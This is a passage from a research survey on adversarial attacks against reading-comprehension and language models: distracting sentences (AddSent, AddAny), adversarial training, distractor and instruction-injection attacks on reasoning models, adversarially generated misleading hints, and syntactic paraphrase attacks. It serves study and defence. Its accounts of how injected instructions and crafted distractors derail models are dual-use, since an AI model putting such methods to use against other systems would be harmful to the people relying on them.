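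The overall difference between 37% and 60% is good evidence that these weights matter, although sentences that keep the important words may simply resemble the question more in general. The repaired examples are less convincing. Three of the five printed examples also move the sentence to the start of the paragraph, so the new position may have contributed. One of the other two may not be valid. The question asks which country Abhisit Vejjajiva was prime minister of, and a person could reasonably hesitate over the repaired sentence, which calls him "chief minister of the country of Chicago".

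### Sentences that fool more than one model

In image classification, adversarial examples built for one network often fool others. Jia and Liang checked whether their added texts transfer in the same way, by choosing a text against one model and testing it on another. These are the F1 scores of the single BiDAF model, which scored 75.5 on clean paragraphs:

| Model used to choose the text | AddSent | AddAny |
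|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, single | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 40.3 | 57.1 |

An AddSent sentence that fools one model is more likely than average to fool another. Sentences chosen against either version of Match-LSTM lowered BiDAF's score to about 40, whereas a random approved sentence lowered it to 45.7. The difference suggests that the models share a weakness.

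AddAny's strings lose much of their effect on a model from a different family, so the search must be finding much that is specific to the model it runs on. Across all pairings of different models, the strings still lowered the score by 13 to 51 points.

Transfer matters because an attacker who can't query the target model thousands of times could run the search on a similar model instead. But for these systems, an AddOneSent sentence would usually work better than a transferred AddAny string, and it requires no model.

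### Easier passages and the question of understanding

Jia and Liang argue that a high SQuAD score is weak evidence of understanding. Their results support this, since anyone who understood the question about ABC would know that a sentence about NBC doesn't answer it.

A model can use both the paragraph and the question and still be misled by a distracting sentence. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) took away one or the other. QANet scored 79.1 with both intact, 14.8 with randomly assigned questions, and 4.0 with passages of random words scattered around the possible answers. It needed both, but the "Champ Bowl" example shows that it could neglect words in the question that a person would consider essential.

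Training on SQuAD rarely penalizes a model for ignoring some of the words. If a paragraph mentions only one Bowl, a model that ignores the word "Super" can still answer correctly. The failures on distracting sentences may therefore be due to the training data, and the same model might learn to read more carefully from different data.

In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) made a reading test easier rather than harder and checked whether models did better. They used RACE, a collection of English exams for middle and high schools with four options per question. Guessing earns 25%, and people score about 90%.

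They trained five models on the ordinary exams, including versions of BiDAF and Mnemonic Reader adapted to choose among options. They then gave away the answers in various ways. The table gives accuracies in per cent for those two models and for the Stanford Attention Reader, the simplest of the five:

| Change to the test | BiDAF | Mnemonic Reader | Stanford Attention Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
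| Sentence stating the answer added to the passage | 42.4 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Passage replaced with that sentence | 46.1 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| Passage replaced with the answer alone | 50.2 | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| "Answer is" and the right option added to the question | 40.6 | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| "Answer is not" and the wrong options added to the question | 34.4 | 27.8 | 37.2 |
| Wrong options taken from other questions | 41.0 | 37.9 | 43.2 |

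Even when the whole passage consisted of the correct answer, BiDAF chose it only half the time. Parikh and colleagues mostly assume that people would find the altered tests trivial, but they did check the one where the wrong options came from other questions. People scored 86.4% on a sample of 500 questions without seeing the passage. The models, which were given the passage, scored about the same as they had before the test was altered, or worse.

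This is strong evidence that the models lacked an ability that students have, since the added sentence was not misleading. It also complicates the popular explanation of the SQuAD failures, that models simply match keywords. A keyword matcher should do very well when the passage contains the question and its answer almost word for word, but adding such a sentence to a RACE passage raised BiDAF's score by less than a point. Adding a similar-looking false sentence to a SQuAD paragraph lowered BiDAF's F1 by about 30 to 40 points.

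This may be partly because the two versions of BiDAF produce answers differently. On SQuAD, the model selects a place in the paragraph, so a single attractive sentence can determine the answer. On RACE, it combines the whole passage into one weighted average and compares that with each option. If every word has equal weight, a 15-word sentence added to a 272-word passage makes up only about 5% of the average. Attention should give the relevant words more weight, but when the question and answer were placed at the end of the passage, the answer's words received less than an equal share of BiDAF's attention in 27% of cases.

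The training data also matters. Parikh and colleagues trained new models on passages that opened with a notice of where the answer was and ended with the answer itself. These models scored between 95% and 99% on new passages of the same kind, so they could learn to find a plainly stated answer. On ordinary RACE exams they scored between 27% and 29%, barely better than guessing. They had learned little beyond how to use the giveaway, much as BiDAF, when retrained on AddSent's sentences, learned mainly to ignore the end of the paragraph.

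Parikh and colleagues conclude that the models only match patterns and have no real understanding of language. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from models that were already poor at RACE. Results from models with 42% accuracy don't show whether a model that had mastered the exams would also struggle with the easy versions.

BERT, which learned from a large amount of general text before training on reading tests, still had some of the same weaknesses. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2019) reports that adding scrambled, unreadable text to the passages lowered its scores by around 50% on average. BERT also did better when it trained on passages with their words shuffled than when it trained without passages, so it used some information that didn't depend on word order.

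The 2017 figures come from models trained from scratch on SQuAD, and Bowman objects to later papers that cite them as if they applied to neural language models in general. Models have changed greatly since then. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 86.5 on AddSent in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023). But distractors still cause errors. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) found that adding one irrelevant sentence, chosen because it misled another model, lowered nine open models' scores on medical questions by 19 to 32 percentage points.

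## Training models to disregard distracting sentences

An obvious remedy for these failures is to add distracting sentences to the training paragraphs and keep the original answers. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF this way, and it did very well on one test but poorly on a slightly different one.

### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original paragraphs plus copies that ended in a distracting sentence, and another on the original paragraphs alone. They used the AddSent program's distracting sentences without correction, because paying people to correct them for the whole training set would have cost too much.

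They tested both models on AddSent and on a variant called AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers. If the question asks for a person, for example, AddSent's fake answer is "Jeff Dean" and AddSentMod's is "Charles Babbage". The F1 scores were:

| Test | Trained on original paragraphs | Trained with distractors | Share of loss recovered |
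|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 75.1 | – |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | 87% |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | 12% |

AddSent lowered the original model's score by 41.0 points, and training recovered 35.6 of them, or 87%. AddSentMod lowered it by 41.5 points, but training recovered only 4.9, or 12%. The two tests were about equally hard for the original model, so the difference comes from what the retrained model had learned.

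Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both rules work well on the perturbed training paragraphs, where the last sentence never contains the answer and "Jeff Dean" is always wrong, so the model can follow them without comparing the added sentence with the question.

However, the model can't have learned to ignore the final sentence of every paragraph. About half of its training paragraphs were clean, and some of those had the answer in the final sentence. If answers were spread evenly over five-sentence paragraphs, a model that never used the final sentence would lose about a fifth of its clean score, but this one lost only 0.7 points. It more likely ignored final sentences that had some other sign of being distractors, such as a close resemblance to the question.

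### Varying the position and the fake answer

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to keep models from learning to spot distracting sentences by their position or by recurring fake answers. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the same type. A fake location, for example, can be any place that answers another training question.

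They used a stronger relative of BiDAF, with word embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence. Perturbed paragraphs made up 20% of its training data. Besides AddSent and AddSentMod, they tested it with AddSent's distractors moved to the start of the paragraph or to a random place:

| Training data | Clean | AddSent (end) | Start | Random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
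| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained with AddSent closely reproduces the earlier result, recovering 88% of the loss on AddSent and 11% on AddSentMod. In the new tests, the distractor's position was a more important part of the shortcut than the fake answers. Moving the distractor from the end to the start lowers this model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowers it by another 5.1.

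Training with AddSentDiverse recovers between 80% and 83% of the loss on all four tests. The clean score falls by 1.16 points, from 84.65 to 83.49, but training with AddSent had already lowered it by 0.89. The model also scores 2.6 points lower on AddSent than the model trained with AddSent, which seems a small drop compared with the gains on the other tests.

Wang and Bansal then varied only where the training distractors went:

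| Place in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Training with distracting sentences at one end of the paragraph gives the best score when the test also puts them at that end, but a much worse score when the test puts them at the other end. Placing them randomly during training gives good scores on both tests.

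They explain this with a simple model of what a network can learn about position. Let X be the distractor's position counted from the start of the paragraph and Y its position counted from the end. The network can learn how often each value occurs in training. For a paragraph of n sentences, they estimate how strongly it will suspect sentence a from position alone as

$$P(X=a)+P(Y=n-a)$$

Random placement makes this value nearly the same for every sentence, so position provides little help. The researchers also used the formula to predict that a model trained with the distractor always in sixth place would handle distractors better at the end of a paragraph than at the start, because SQuAD paragraphs are short and the sixth sentence is often near the end. That model scored 77.73 with the distractor at the end and 64.42 with it at the start. When the training distractor was always in third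 place, the scores were much closer, at 75.47 and 72.79.

Varying the fake answers mattered less. A model trained with random placement but AddSent's fixed answers scored 77.37 on distractors at the start, almost the same as the full method's 77.45. When the test used different fake answers, that model scored 73.65 and the full method scored 77.06.

In all these tests, as in the training data, every distractor is a single sentence built by AddSent's rules. A model could do well by rejecting any sentence that closely matches the question except for a changed name or number. That is a useful skill, but the model might also have learned to spot the awkward phrasing that the rules produce. The scores don't show how it would handle a distractor that someone wrote from scratch or spread over two sentences.

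### Adding synonyms and antonyms

AddSent's antonyms are hard for a model to detect because ordinary word embeddings don't distinguish opposites well. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two extra yes-or-no features for each word in the question and the paragraph. These indicate whether the other text contains a synonym of the word and whether it contains an antonym, according to WordNet.

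| Training | Features | Clean | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | No | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| SQuAD only | Yes | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| With AddSentDiverse | No | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| With AddSentDiverse | Yes | 84.49 | 78.91 |

Wang and Bansal conclude that the features make the model more robust only when combined with adversarial training. They explain that ordinary SQuAD paragraphs contain few distracting sentences with an antonym of a question word, so the model has little opportunity to learn that an antonym means the sentence may be misleading.

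The explanation is plausible, but the scores support only part of the conclusion. On AddSent, the features add about the same amount with ordinary training (2.15 points) as with adversarial training (1.96). The difference is clearer on clean text, where the features have no effect after ordinary training but recover 1.00 of the 1.16 points lost through adversarial training. The 1.96-point gain on AddSent is also arguably more impressive when only 7.7 points of the loss remain.

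The features also suit this test unusually well, because AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet too, but they address only some of the distractors. Among 100 distractors that fooled the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17. Some had more than one change.

The final model's remaining errors are consistent with that count. In 46 cases it chose words from the distractor, mainly when the distractor had a changed name or was so badly formed that it actually answered the question. Another 88 errors, nearly two thirds of the total, were on questions that the model got wrong even without a distractor.

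### Are reasoning models still distracted?

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to notice that a sentence is irrelevant. Many of them do notice on simple logic problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a test in which open models had to follow a four-step deduction with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most remained stable with 32 extra rules, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes even with 128. But a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got only 65% right when there were 64 extra rules.

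Logic problems are useful because their validity can be proved. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses distractor rules that share terms with the real rules but don't change which conclusions follow. Accuracy fell as the number of distractor rules rose from 0 to 20, though it fell less for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting than for the other models.

Distractors that resemble the question can do much more harm. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added text to 11 existing tests. They used random documents, random chat histories, and misleading passages that a language model had written for each question. The table gives accuracies in per cent on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition:

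| Model | Test | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| | AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| | AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| | AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |

Misleading text cut Gemini's score on MuSiQue by more than half but barely affected its performance in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. A single test is therefore a poor measure of how easily a model is distracted.

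Some of the drops in performance on MuSiQue may come from invalid items. Lee and colleagues removed any added text that helped with the answer, but a misleading passage can also contradict the real documents, so that a reader can't tell which to believe. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a false statement about the solution doesn't change the right answer.

Their headline drop of up to 80% is also less dramatic than it sounds. It comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and compares harmonic means, which a single score near zero can pull down sharply. On one test of tool use, that model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average over the 11 tests fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

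In Lee and colleagues' results, Gemini's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94.0 to 90.0 with a random document and to 60.5 with misleading text. They nevertheless cite the fall to 60.5 as evidence that random text alone can make models misbehave.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably keep models from being distracted. As the added text became more similar to the question, models wrote more and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that the models spent the extra steps on text that looked relevant. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points on mathematics problems with distractors, although they wrote about five times as much as ordinary models.

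### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues compared several ways to make three open models more robust. Their training set combined questions with random or misleading text, and sometimes with a helpful hint. The methods were:

- **Prompting:** instructions that help the model search through a large amount of text, with no training.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns to imitate the answers in the training set.
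- **Outcome reward:** the model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce those that a second model, acting as judge, marks correct.
- **Outcome and evidence reward:** the model also earns a reward if it copies or paraphrases the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning. The judge compares this part with the correct reference.

The evidence reward addresses a weakness of rewarding only the answer. A model can answer correctly from memory or by luck, without separating the evidence from the distractor. An outcome reward gives that answer the same score as one based on the right passage.

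These are the ordinary averages over the 11 tests with misleading text:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Prompting | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Outcome reward | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Outcome and evidence reward | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

The evidence reward adds about 2 to 3 points to the gain from the outcome reward in each case, but for the two smaller models most of the improvement comes from the outcome reward. The largest model improves by only 2.4 points in total.

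For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined method recovers 72% of the performance lost to misleading text. Part of this gain probably comes from training having improved the model in general, since on four of the 11 tests the trained model did better with misleading text than the original did without it. The training distractors came from different sources than the test distractors, but Lee and colleagues generated the misleading ones in both sets by the same procedure, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on other kinds of misleading text.

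### Distractors that give instructions

Some added text tells the model to do something else. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an unrelated task, such as a sum or a logic puzzle, with an instruction that conflicted with the real task. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the accuracies were:

| Model | No added text | Arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Instruction without a puzzle |
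|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | under 1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 15.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B scored near zero, which suggests that they were following the inserted instruction, because a confused model guessing among four options would still get about a quarter of the questions right. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the extra reasoning that the puzzles trigger, but instructions without a puzzle lowered scores about as much on this test, so the instruction itself is the simpler explanation.

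To train models to resist, they inserted distractors of varied types at varied positions into ordinary requests and had three reasoning models answer them. A judge model separated correct answers from distracted ones, and further checks by people and a model selected the best. Supervised fine-tuning used about 5,100 good answers. Another method, direct preference optimisation, used 1,500 pairs to make the good answer more likely than the distracted one. Accuracies on MMLU-Redux with distractors were:

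| Model | Before training | Preferences only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Share of loss recovered by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2 | 30.0 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 14.4 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 4.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 67% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 7.2 | 7.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 71% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement here, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiments it made models worse in eight of nine comparisons. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can learn a single rule from examples, to ignore stray instructions, but choosing between pieces of evidence requires a new judgment for each question. The careful selection of answers may also have helped. But the training and test distractors came from the same five categories of puzzle, so these gains are closer to the AddSent result than to the AddSentMod one.

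Stray instructions can also be innocent, such as an editor's note left in a document to be translated. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid three such notes in each text. A model passed only if it did the task correctly and ignored all three. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 66.0% of the time and the largest 37.6%, apparently because larger models treated more of the notes as requests.

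They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples in which the task and the text came in one message. Its pass rate on that format rose from 54.0% to 66.0%. It also rose on two formats left out of training, from 63.4% to 66.3% when the text came in an earlier message and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Scores on two general instruction-following tests also rose slightly. But the notes in all three formats came from the same collection of intentions, so the two formats left out of training test transfer to new layouts more than to new distractions.

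### Distractors that change during training

Newer training sets vary the amount of irrelevant text, much as Wang and Bansal varied the position of distracting sentences and the fake answers in them. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes adding one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant passages to each example without changing the correct output. A model that relies on position or command-like phrasing then gets some versions wrong.

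The difficulty of the distractors also matters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built word problems from a graph of quantities and added quantities that the solution doesn't use. When they increased the number of irrelevant facts in five-step problems from 1 to 15, the share that GPT-4.1 solved without a wrong step fell from 26% to 2%. They found that training on problems with many distractors made models more robust, even on problems outside the range used in training.

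A fixed set of distractors loses its force once a model has learned to resist it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, therefore had one model both write misleading hints and solve mathematics problems that contained them. If p(q) is the model's success rate on problem q and p(q, h) is its success rate with hint h added, the reward for writing the hint is

$$R(q,h)=p(q)-p(q,h)$$

Suppose the model solves a problem in all eight attempts without the hint and in two of eight with it. The reward is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If the model had solved it only twice without the hint, the reward could not exceed 0.25, so the reward is highest for hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve. Solving a problem correctly earns a separate reward, with or without a hint. The search for harmful hints continues throughout training, much like the inner maximisation in Mądry and colleagues'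 objective for images.

When training used hints that the original model had written before training, success fell by more than 5 points in 8.7% of steps in the first half of training and 3.9% in the second half. When the hints kept changing, the share of steps with such drops rose from 18.4% to 20.4%.

The method also improved performance on clean problems. Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 47.8 to 58.0, while two kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget reached 52.1 and 53.7. This is better than in the SQuAD experiments, where performance on clean examples fell slightly, although those models didn't learn by trial and error.

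Gains on other kinds of distractor were smaller and less consistent. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on irrelevant text that Gemini 3 Flash had written from different instructions. Training nearly halved the loss of accuracy on general-knowledge questions, from 9.39 to 4.91, and reduced it from 19.03 to 16.21 on elementary science. On school mathematics, the subject closest to the training problems, the loss barely changed, from 2.96 to 3.05.

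Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model also hurt stronger models, lowering GPT-5.1's average on seven mathematics tests from 39.6 to 35.7 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4 to 73.2. The hints usually begin with a correct step and then add a false one, which makes them harder to dismiss than an unrelated sentence.

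## Rewriting sentences with a different grammar

Unlike adding a distracting sentence, paraphrasing changes the existing text and has to keep its meaning. This is hard to automate because a program that rearranges a sentence can easily lose a negation or a clause. Iyyer and colleagues trained a neural network, called a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), that takes a sentence and a grammatical form and writes a paraphrase in that form.

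### Training pairs from back-translation

Such a network has to learn from many pairs of sentences that share a meaning but differ in grammar, and in 2018 no large public collection of them existed. Iyyer and colleagues created the pairs by back-translation. They took a parallel corpus of English sentences matched with Czech ones and used a translation system to turn the Czech sentences into English. This gave each original English sentence a second English version, for a total of more than 50 million pairs.

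The second version often has a different structure from the first. To label the difference, Iyyer and colleagues ran a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases. For "She drove home." the parse is

`(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`

S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase, and the inner labels mark the pronoun, the verb and the noun. In each training example, the network received the first sentence and the parse of the second, and had to produce the second sentence. It therefore learned to take the meaning from the sentence and the grammar from the parse. Iyyer and colleagues also trained it on the reversed pairs to offset the translation system's biases.

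### From a template to a sentence

A full parse can contain hundreds of symbols, and few users would want to write one. Iyyer and colleagues let users give a template instead, which is the top two levels of the parse. For "She drove home.", the template describes a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

With only a template to go on, however, the network often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences. It seemed to need the full parse to decide how long the sentence should be and how to order its clauses. The final system therefore works in two stages:

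1. A parse generator takes the parse of the original sentence and the template, and writes a full parse that fits the template.
2. SCPN takes the original sentence and the new parse, and writes the paraphrase one word at a time.

At step t, the second network updates its internal state h from three vectors:

$$h_t=\mathrm{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\,a_t;\,z_t])$$

LSTM is a type of recurrent network, and w is the embedding of the previous word. The vectors a and z are weighted averages over the original sentence and the target parse, respectively. Both sets of weights change at each step, so the network can give more weight to the phrase it is filling in.

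One film review in the tests contained the sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer". Given a template that opens with a prepositional phrase, SCPN produced "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The words are almost the same, but a classifier that had classified the first version correctly got the second one wrong.

Some templates don't suit some sentences. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and an awkward template, SCPN produced "look at the time the thief comes". Iyyer and colleagues used only the 20 most common templates. They kept a paraphrase only if it scored at least 0.5 for overlap with the original in short word sequences and at least 0.7 on a learned measure of similarity in meaning.

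### How good the paraphrases were

Crowd workers rated filtered paraphrases from SCPN and from ordinary back-translation, which went from English to Czech and back with no control over the grammar. The figures are percentages:

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with a full parse | 63.7 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| SCPN with a template | 62.3 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
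| Back-translation | 65.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 |

Controlling the grammar cost almost nothing in quality. But nearly a fifth of the outputs weren't paraphrases at all, even after the filters.

SCPN followed the requested template 51.6% of the time, and 64.5% when it was given the full parse of a real target sentence. The parse generator matched the template 99.9% of the time, so nearly all the failures arose when SCPN turned the parse into words. Iyyer and colleagues point out that the measure is harsh, since one wrong phrase near the top of the parse counts as a miss. Back-translation, which mostly replaces words, matched the target template in only 11.1% of cases and kept the original sentence's template in 28.7%.

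### Fooling two classifiers

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two small recurrent networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other classified sentence pairs for entailment, a task also called natural language inference, and for this one they rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. They paraphrased each test example using either ten templates or the ten most probable back-translations. An example counted as broken if the classifier was right on the original and wrong on at least one paraphrase.

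Iyyer and colleagues then paraphrased the training sentences with the same templates, added the results to the training data with the original labels, and retrained. All figures are percentages, and "valid" gives the share of adversarial examples to which crowd workers assigned the original label:

| Paraphrases | Task | Valid | Broken before | Broken after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
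|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | Sentiment | 77.1 | 41.8 | 31.4 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| SCPN | Entailment | 77.7 | 33.8 | 19.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Back-translation | Sentiment | 68.1 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Back-translation | Entailment | 81.0 | 20.4 | 11.2 | 82.1 | 82.0 |

The 41.8% counts a sentence as a failure if the model gets any of its ten paraphrases wrong, so the failure rate for a typical paraphrase is much lower. If errors were independent, a rate of 5.3% per paraphrase would produce the same figure. This counting rule may also favour SCPN over back-translation, because ten templates give ten different structures, while the ten likeliest back-translations of a sentence tend to be similar and so give the model fewer separate chances to fail.

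Validity of about 77% means that people would have labelled nearly one adversarial example in four differently from the original sentence. In those cases, the classifier's changed prediction may have been correct. For instance, one SCPN paraphrase dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a favourable review.

As a crude correction, multiplying the two figures leaves about 32% of the sentiment examples and 26% of the entailment examples broken by valid paraphrases, compared with 14% and 17% for back-translation. This correction is probably too severe, because an example with several misleading paraphrases needs only one valid one to count, and people disagree with some labels even when the sentence is unchanged. The attack still works, but somewhat less well than the uncorrected figures suggest. The validity figures rest on 100 examples per system and task, too few to establish that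 SCPN's sentiment paraphrases were more valid than the back-translated ones.

### What training on the paraphrases achieved

Training on SCPN's paraphrases removed about a quarter of the breaks in sentiment and two fifths of those in entailment, and hardly changed test accuracy. Back-translation nearly halved the breaks in entailment but did nothing for sentiment, where it also lowered test accuracy by 0.8 points. Iyyer and colleagues attribute this failure to back-translation's lack of grammatical variety, but that doesn't explain why it worked for entailment. Wrong labels may have contributed to the poor sentiment result, since back-translated sentiment examples had the lowest validity of the four sets.

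Invalid paraphrases also make the scores after training harder to interpret. They stay in the test with their original labels, so a classifier that had become over-stable, meaning it learned to keep its original answer even when the paraphrase had lost the sentiment, would appear more robust.

The bigger limit, which Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge, is that the training and test paraphrases came from the same templates. They also came from the same network, so the classifier could have learned patterns specific to that network, such as the kinds of phrase it tends to drop. Jia and Liang's retrained model did well on familiar distractors and badly on slightly different ones, and Iyyer and colleagues' results don't rule out the same outcome. A stronger test would use unfamiliar templates, or paraphrases by people or another system.

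### Grammar and wording in large language models

Changing only the grammar of a sentence now does little harm to models' accuracy. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a parser to find which transformations suited each sentence, such as active to passive, and had a language model apply them. For example, "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea that ..." became "The idea that ... was proposed by Abraham Maslow". In a separate version, they replaced words with synonyms. Across 23 models, the grammatical changes lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by an average of 1.64 points, compared with 7.72 for the synonyms.

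Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on grammar. But the comparison is uneven, because the grammatical changes affect only the main clause, while the synonyms also alter the answer options. One swap turned Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities", which could also confuse a psychology student. On SQuAD, where the program had to leave the answer intact, the losses from the two kinds of change were much closer, at 2.72 and 3.38 points of F1.

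A model can change many of its answers with little effect on its average accuracy, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice tests. On average, a model's answer varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking barely changed.

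Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent ones were less accurate, which they could not fully explain. One reason may be that some models always picked the same option. In the paper's results, six of these models scored between 22% and 27% on every test, with almost identical results.

### Separating wording from chance and scoring

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that paraphrasing a question changed whether the answer was right in up to about 23% of cases, though overall accuracy usually moved little. Some of this variation could be chance, because a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. In their follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), they asked four models each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built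 around common misconceptions, two of Qwen3 8B's answers to a question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Wording had a clear effect beyond chance in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The main experiment covered more than 20 models. The median model answered 37% of MMLU questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The median was 55% for TruthfulQA and between 20% and 24% for mathematics and tool use. Invalid paraphrases are unlikely to explain much of this inconsistency, because human annotators agreed with the automatic check of meaning on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined.

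Faghih and colleagues also show why an average over wordings isn't enough. Let A be the share of wordings of a question that a model answers correctly. The chance that it succeeds on all of k randomly chosen wordings, and the chance that it succeeds on at least one, are

$$\mathbb{E}[A^k]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-A)^k\big]$$

where E is the average over questions. Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly in every wording and never answers the rest, while another has an even chance on every wording of every question. Both average 50%. Over five wordings, the first succeeds every time on 50% of questions and the second on only 3%, but the second succeeds at least once on 97%. The second model is better if someone can check the answers and try again, and the first is better if nobody will notice a mistake.

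Some of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, reworded the instructions around test questions in 12 ways. On a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged the written answers.

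Hua and colleagues conclude that the wording of prompts has minimal impact on correctness. Their human annotations support a weaker claim, that average correctness stayed steady while many individual answers changed. All 12 versions of a prompt gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions that people checked, and on only 52% of those from a graduate-level science test.

The largest drops in accuracy come from scoring models on their worst result across many versions of a problem. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, made about 20 versions of each problem and report that Phi-4's accuracy on school mathematics falls from 93.4% to 38.2% if it has to get every version right. Some versions go well beyond paraphrase, for example by splitting a problem into a series of questions, and no human readers checked that the answers stayed the same. Adding white space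 alone made 11.7% of the models' correct answers wrong, so part of the effect probably has little to do with meaning or grammar.

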